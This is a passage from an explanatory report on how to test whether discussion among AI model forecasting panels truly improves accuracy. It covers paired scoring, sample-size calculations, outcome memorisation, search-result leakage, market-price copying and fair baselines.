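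The ransom question suggests that this order can work. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it to specify victims who pay, all ten experts in the two panels gave first estimates within 6 per cent of $550,000, before seeing one another's answers. The panels still disagreed about how the most capable AI model would affect the average ransom. GPT-5.1's experts put it at $650,000 to $750,000, and Opus's at $900,000 to $1.4 million. That disagreement was about the effect of AI rather than the wording, and a single average would have hidden it.

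## How can a panel be tested for a real gain from discussion?

Nobody can yet score a panel's estimate of a risk in 2100, but an organiser can test the panel's procedure on questions that resolve within weeks. The test has to distinguish gains due to discussion from gains the models could have made by answering more often, remembering the outcome or copying a market price.

### The order of the test

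1. Choose questions that are still open. Write down the pooling formula, the score, the main comparison and the number of questions.
2. Have each model forecast alone, and store these first forecasts where nobody can change them.
3. Run the exchange.
4. Ask each model for a second forecast that the other members won't see, since models sometimes repeat a majority's answer in public and give another in private.
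5. Pool the first forecasts, then the second, by the same formula. When the questions settle, subtract one log loss from the other on each question and average the differences.

The plan should also set how close to 0 or 1 a forecast may go. If discussion moves a panel from 0.95 to 0.99 on an event that doesn't happen, its log loss on that question rises by 1.61. This raises the average over 202 questions by 0.008, which is large when the gain being tested for is about 0.02.

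Taking the change in score on each question removes most of the noise, because a hard question is hard both before and after discussion. In the mixed panels with shared notes that Schneider and Schramm tested, log loss had a standard deviation of about 0.61 across questions in each round, but the change between rounds had a standard deviation of only 0.117.

Alur and colleagues test whether such differences are significant. They shift the differences to average zero, draw 10,000 random samples from them, and see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. Separate error margins around the two scores could easily miss a small but steady gain.

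### What else the extra calls could buy

Schneider and Schramm compared each panel only with its own first forecasts, which took half as many calls. Two more versions of the panel make the comparison fairer.

| Version | What each of the three models does | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | Answers once | 3 |
| Discussion | Answers, reads the others' answers, answers again | 6 |
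| Rethinking alone | Answers, reviews its own reasoning, answers again | 6 |
| More forecasts | Answers twice from scratch | 6 |

All four versions can share the same three first forecasts, so the test takes 12 calls per question. If discussion beats the last version, it justifies the calls it uses. If it beats rethinking alone, seeing the other members' answers probably helped beyond the benefit of a second look.

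*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) shows why a test needs to compare discussion with both the panel's first answers and rethinking alone. It compared debate among three agents with a vote on their first answers and with rethinking alone, on questions with known answers. Debate did little better than the vote. It did much better than rethinking for a Llama model, but largely because rethinking had made that model's answers worse. A study that compared debate only with rethinking could have reported a clear gain from discussion.

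Debate also made all three agents agree on a wrong answer more often. After twelve rounds, the three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered their answers alone.

Calls also differ in size. In the system that Li and colleagues built, the six calls for one question used about 17,700 input tokens (pieces of words) and 1,800 output tokens. A single forecast by one copy used 3,300 input tokens and 200 output tokens. One discussion would therefore cost as much as five to nine independent forecasts, depending on the provider's prices for input and output.

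Leaving out the equal-cost version probably matters less for strong models. Going from three forecasts to six improves the Brier score by only 0.0008, according to the formula fitted earlier to the copies that Alur and colleagues ran. That is about a tenth of the gain reported for mixed panels after an exchange. Weaker models could gain much more from the extra forecasts because their answers vary more from one attempt to the next.

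### How many questions?

Let s be the standard deviation of the differences between rounds, and d the gain the test should be able to detect. The number of questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of size d if it exists. Mixed panels with shared notes had a standard deviation of 0.117, so detecting a log-loss gain of 0.02 would take about 270 questions. When each member read a different note, the standard deviation was 0.237, and the test would need about 1,100. Without pairing, the test with shared notes would need about 14,700 questions for each version of the panel.

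Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a gain of 0.01 takes between about 1,100 and 4,400 questions. The next table applies the same calculation to published tests of discussion, showing the chance that each would have detected a true gain of 0.02 if its differences had varied as much as Schneider and Schramm's.

| Test | Questions | Chance of detection, s = 0.117 | Chance of detection, s = 0.237 |
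|---|---|---|---|
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, football | 44 | 21% | 9% |
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | 100 | 40% | 13% |
| Schneider and Schramm | 202 | 68% | 22% |
| Li and colleagues, FutureX | 231 | 74% | 25% |
| Li and colleagues, prediction markets | 250 | 77% | 27% |
| Undergraduate thesis on Manifold questions | 483 | 96% | 46% |

This is only a rough guide, because the studies used different models and some used other scores. For panels of copies, the last column is the better guide, since Schneider and Schramm's copies had standard deviations of 0.194 and 0.308. Most of these tests were therefore more likely to miss a gain of 0.02 than to find it, so their null results are only weak evidence against gains of that size.

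Small tests also overstate the gains they detect. With 202 questions and a standard deviation of 0.117, a measured gain must be at least 0.016 to be significant. If the true gain were 0.01, every significant result in favour of discussion would overstate it by at least 60 per cent.

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. If they come in groups of five about the same event, and the differences within a group correlate at 0.2, the test needs 1.8 times as many questions, or nearly 490 instead of 270. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that even a knowledge test with 12,032 questions could not reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models. Treating questions on the same subject as related raised that number to six.

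There are enough questions to test a panel. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 settled markets on Polymarket. But once a question has settled, the models may have been exposed to the answer.

### Questions the models may remember

Douven measured how much this can distort a comparison. On 208 settled questions from Manifold, the average forecast of five small models that run on a local computer had a Brier score of 0.345, which was 35.8 per cent worse than the 0.254 scored by the average of ten larger cloud models. On 94 questions that settled after every model's training data ended, the scores were 0.340 and 0.312, a gap of 8.9 per cent. The gap shrank mainly because the large models' score got worse. The ranking of individual models also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping from second place to ninth.

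Some of that lost lead may have come from legitimate knowledge, since the large models also knew more about recent events. The small models' training data ended between March 2023 and September 2024, while some large models' data ended as late as August 2025.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can't establish whether it memorised answers. The study tested five leading models only on questions that settled after their training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still scored better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, a pattern auditors usually read as memorisation.

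To measure memorisation directly, one study trained two copies of a model on the same material, except that one copy's documents stated how the questions had turned out. One such document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. A faint memory of the outcome therefore helps a model about as much as an exchange appears to help a mixed panel. Even a vague memory can bring much of the benefit of a perfect one because the Brier score squares the error. If an event happens and the model would have forecast 0.4 without any memory of it, the squared error is 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, cuts the squared error to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction a perfect memory would bring.

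Memorisation can look like a gain from discussion when only one panel member remembers the outcome. Suppose that on one question in twenty, one model recalls that the event happened and forecasts 0.98, while the other two forecast 0.6, so the median is 0.6. The confident model then supplies convincing details, and all three settle on 0.9. Log loss on that question falls from 0.51 to 0.11. Averaged over all the questions, the gain is 0.02, even if discussion did nothing on the others.

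Copies of one model would mostly have memorised the same things, so they would gain little from sharing them. Memorisation could therefore produce the pattern that Schneider and Schramm found, in which mixed panels improved and copies did not. The researchers checked that the models' stated training cutoffs came before the questions were published, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. It then gave the date and place of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, although it might have guessed them from earlier reports that the meeting was planned.

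Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months' margin or using the model's release date, since its training data can't be more recent than that. By the release-date rule, the tournament questions from spring 2025 were too old for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that August and September. There is no evidence that either model recalled an answer from its training data. The football study found a similar gain with forecasts made before the matches, when there were no results to recall.

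### Search results from the future

Researchers who test on old questions usually restrict the search engine to pages dated before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works on 393 settled Metaculus questions. Google's date filter, which did better than DuckDuckGo's, let through at least one page with major information from after the question opened for 71 per cent of them, and at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41 per cent.

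Pages change after publication, and a sidebar can show today's headlines next to an old article. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

On 93 questions where such pages turned up, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent. With pages that leaked major information, it scored 0.108.

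Discussion spreads whatever one member has found, including a leaked answer. If each of three members independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a leaking page, at least one will do so on about 27 per cent of questions. Before discussion, a single informed member has little effect on the median, but afterwards all three may know the answer. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing the documents in advance, discarding any with a suspicious date and having a model review the rest. They describe the remaining set as heavily audited but not provably free of leaks. Testing the panel on questions that are still open avoids the problem.

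### Copying the market

Even open questions may already come with a good forecast, because many of them are taken from prediction markets. *The copier line*, the August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price it was shown. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 50, copying the price scores 70.93. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. The price has helped models since the benchmark began. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the best model shown the crowd's forecast had a Brier score of 0.122, where lower is better, and the best without it had 0.136.

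A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster with the same news would reach a similar number. But if one member finds the price and the others adopt it during the discussion, the panel's score improves because of the traders' work. The organiser should either hide the price from every member or show it to all of them before the first forecasts. Paleka and colleagues favour showing it and measuring how far a system improves on it. To improve on the price, the discussion then has to add something the market missed.

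### What the panel has to beat

A panel can improve after discussion and still do worse than a forecaster who gives every question the same probability. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists a Brier score of 0.333 for a forecaster that picks probabilities at random, which is far too easy a target. A constant forecast at the base rate is much harder to beat. On the FutureX questions used by Li and colleagues, 35.5 per cent of which resolved Yes, it scored 0.229. Debate among copies of a model beat averaging on those questions, but its score of 0.243 was still worse than the constant forecast's.

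That constant was calculated from the outcomes, which no forecaster knows in advance. A fair version uses the share of Yes answers among older questions of the same kind. If the organiser had guessed 30 per cent, the constant forecast would still have scored 0.232. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares models with the base rate to test whether they add any information, and uses paired comparisons to test whether one model beats another.

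The organiser must also compare the panel's forecasts after discussion with those of its best single member, chosen before the test. Without this comparison, discussion can look more useful than it is, because a panel can improve and still do worse than its strongest member. Choosing the member after the test would overstate its skill. If three equally good models' average scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the one that scores best will seem about 0.008 better than it is. Paleka and colleagues add that a forecaster can top a table by betting everything on one election that affects many questions, so it is safer to choose the member on questions from several periods.

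Finally, every method should get the same chance to correct its calibration. Li and colleagues' complete system, which includes the formula that pulls forecasts towards 0.30, beat uncorrected debate by 0.024 on the prediction-market questions and 0.043 on FutureX. When debate received the same correction, the leads shrank to 0.008 and 0.006, and neither was statistically significant. Most of the apparent advantage came from correcting only one method.

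Even that comparison slightly favours their system, because they had chosen the correction to suit its forecasts. A fairer test would fit the same type of formula separately to each method, using the same older questions. Without older questions, the organiser can divide the test set into five parts, fit the formula on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. Li and colleagues did this for their system and got 0.156 instead of 0.158, so choosing the correction on the test questions had not made the original score look too good.
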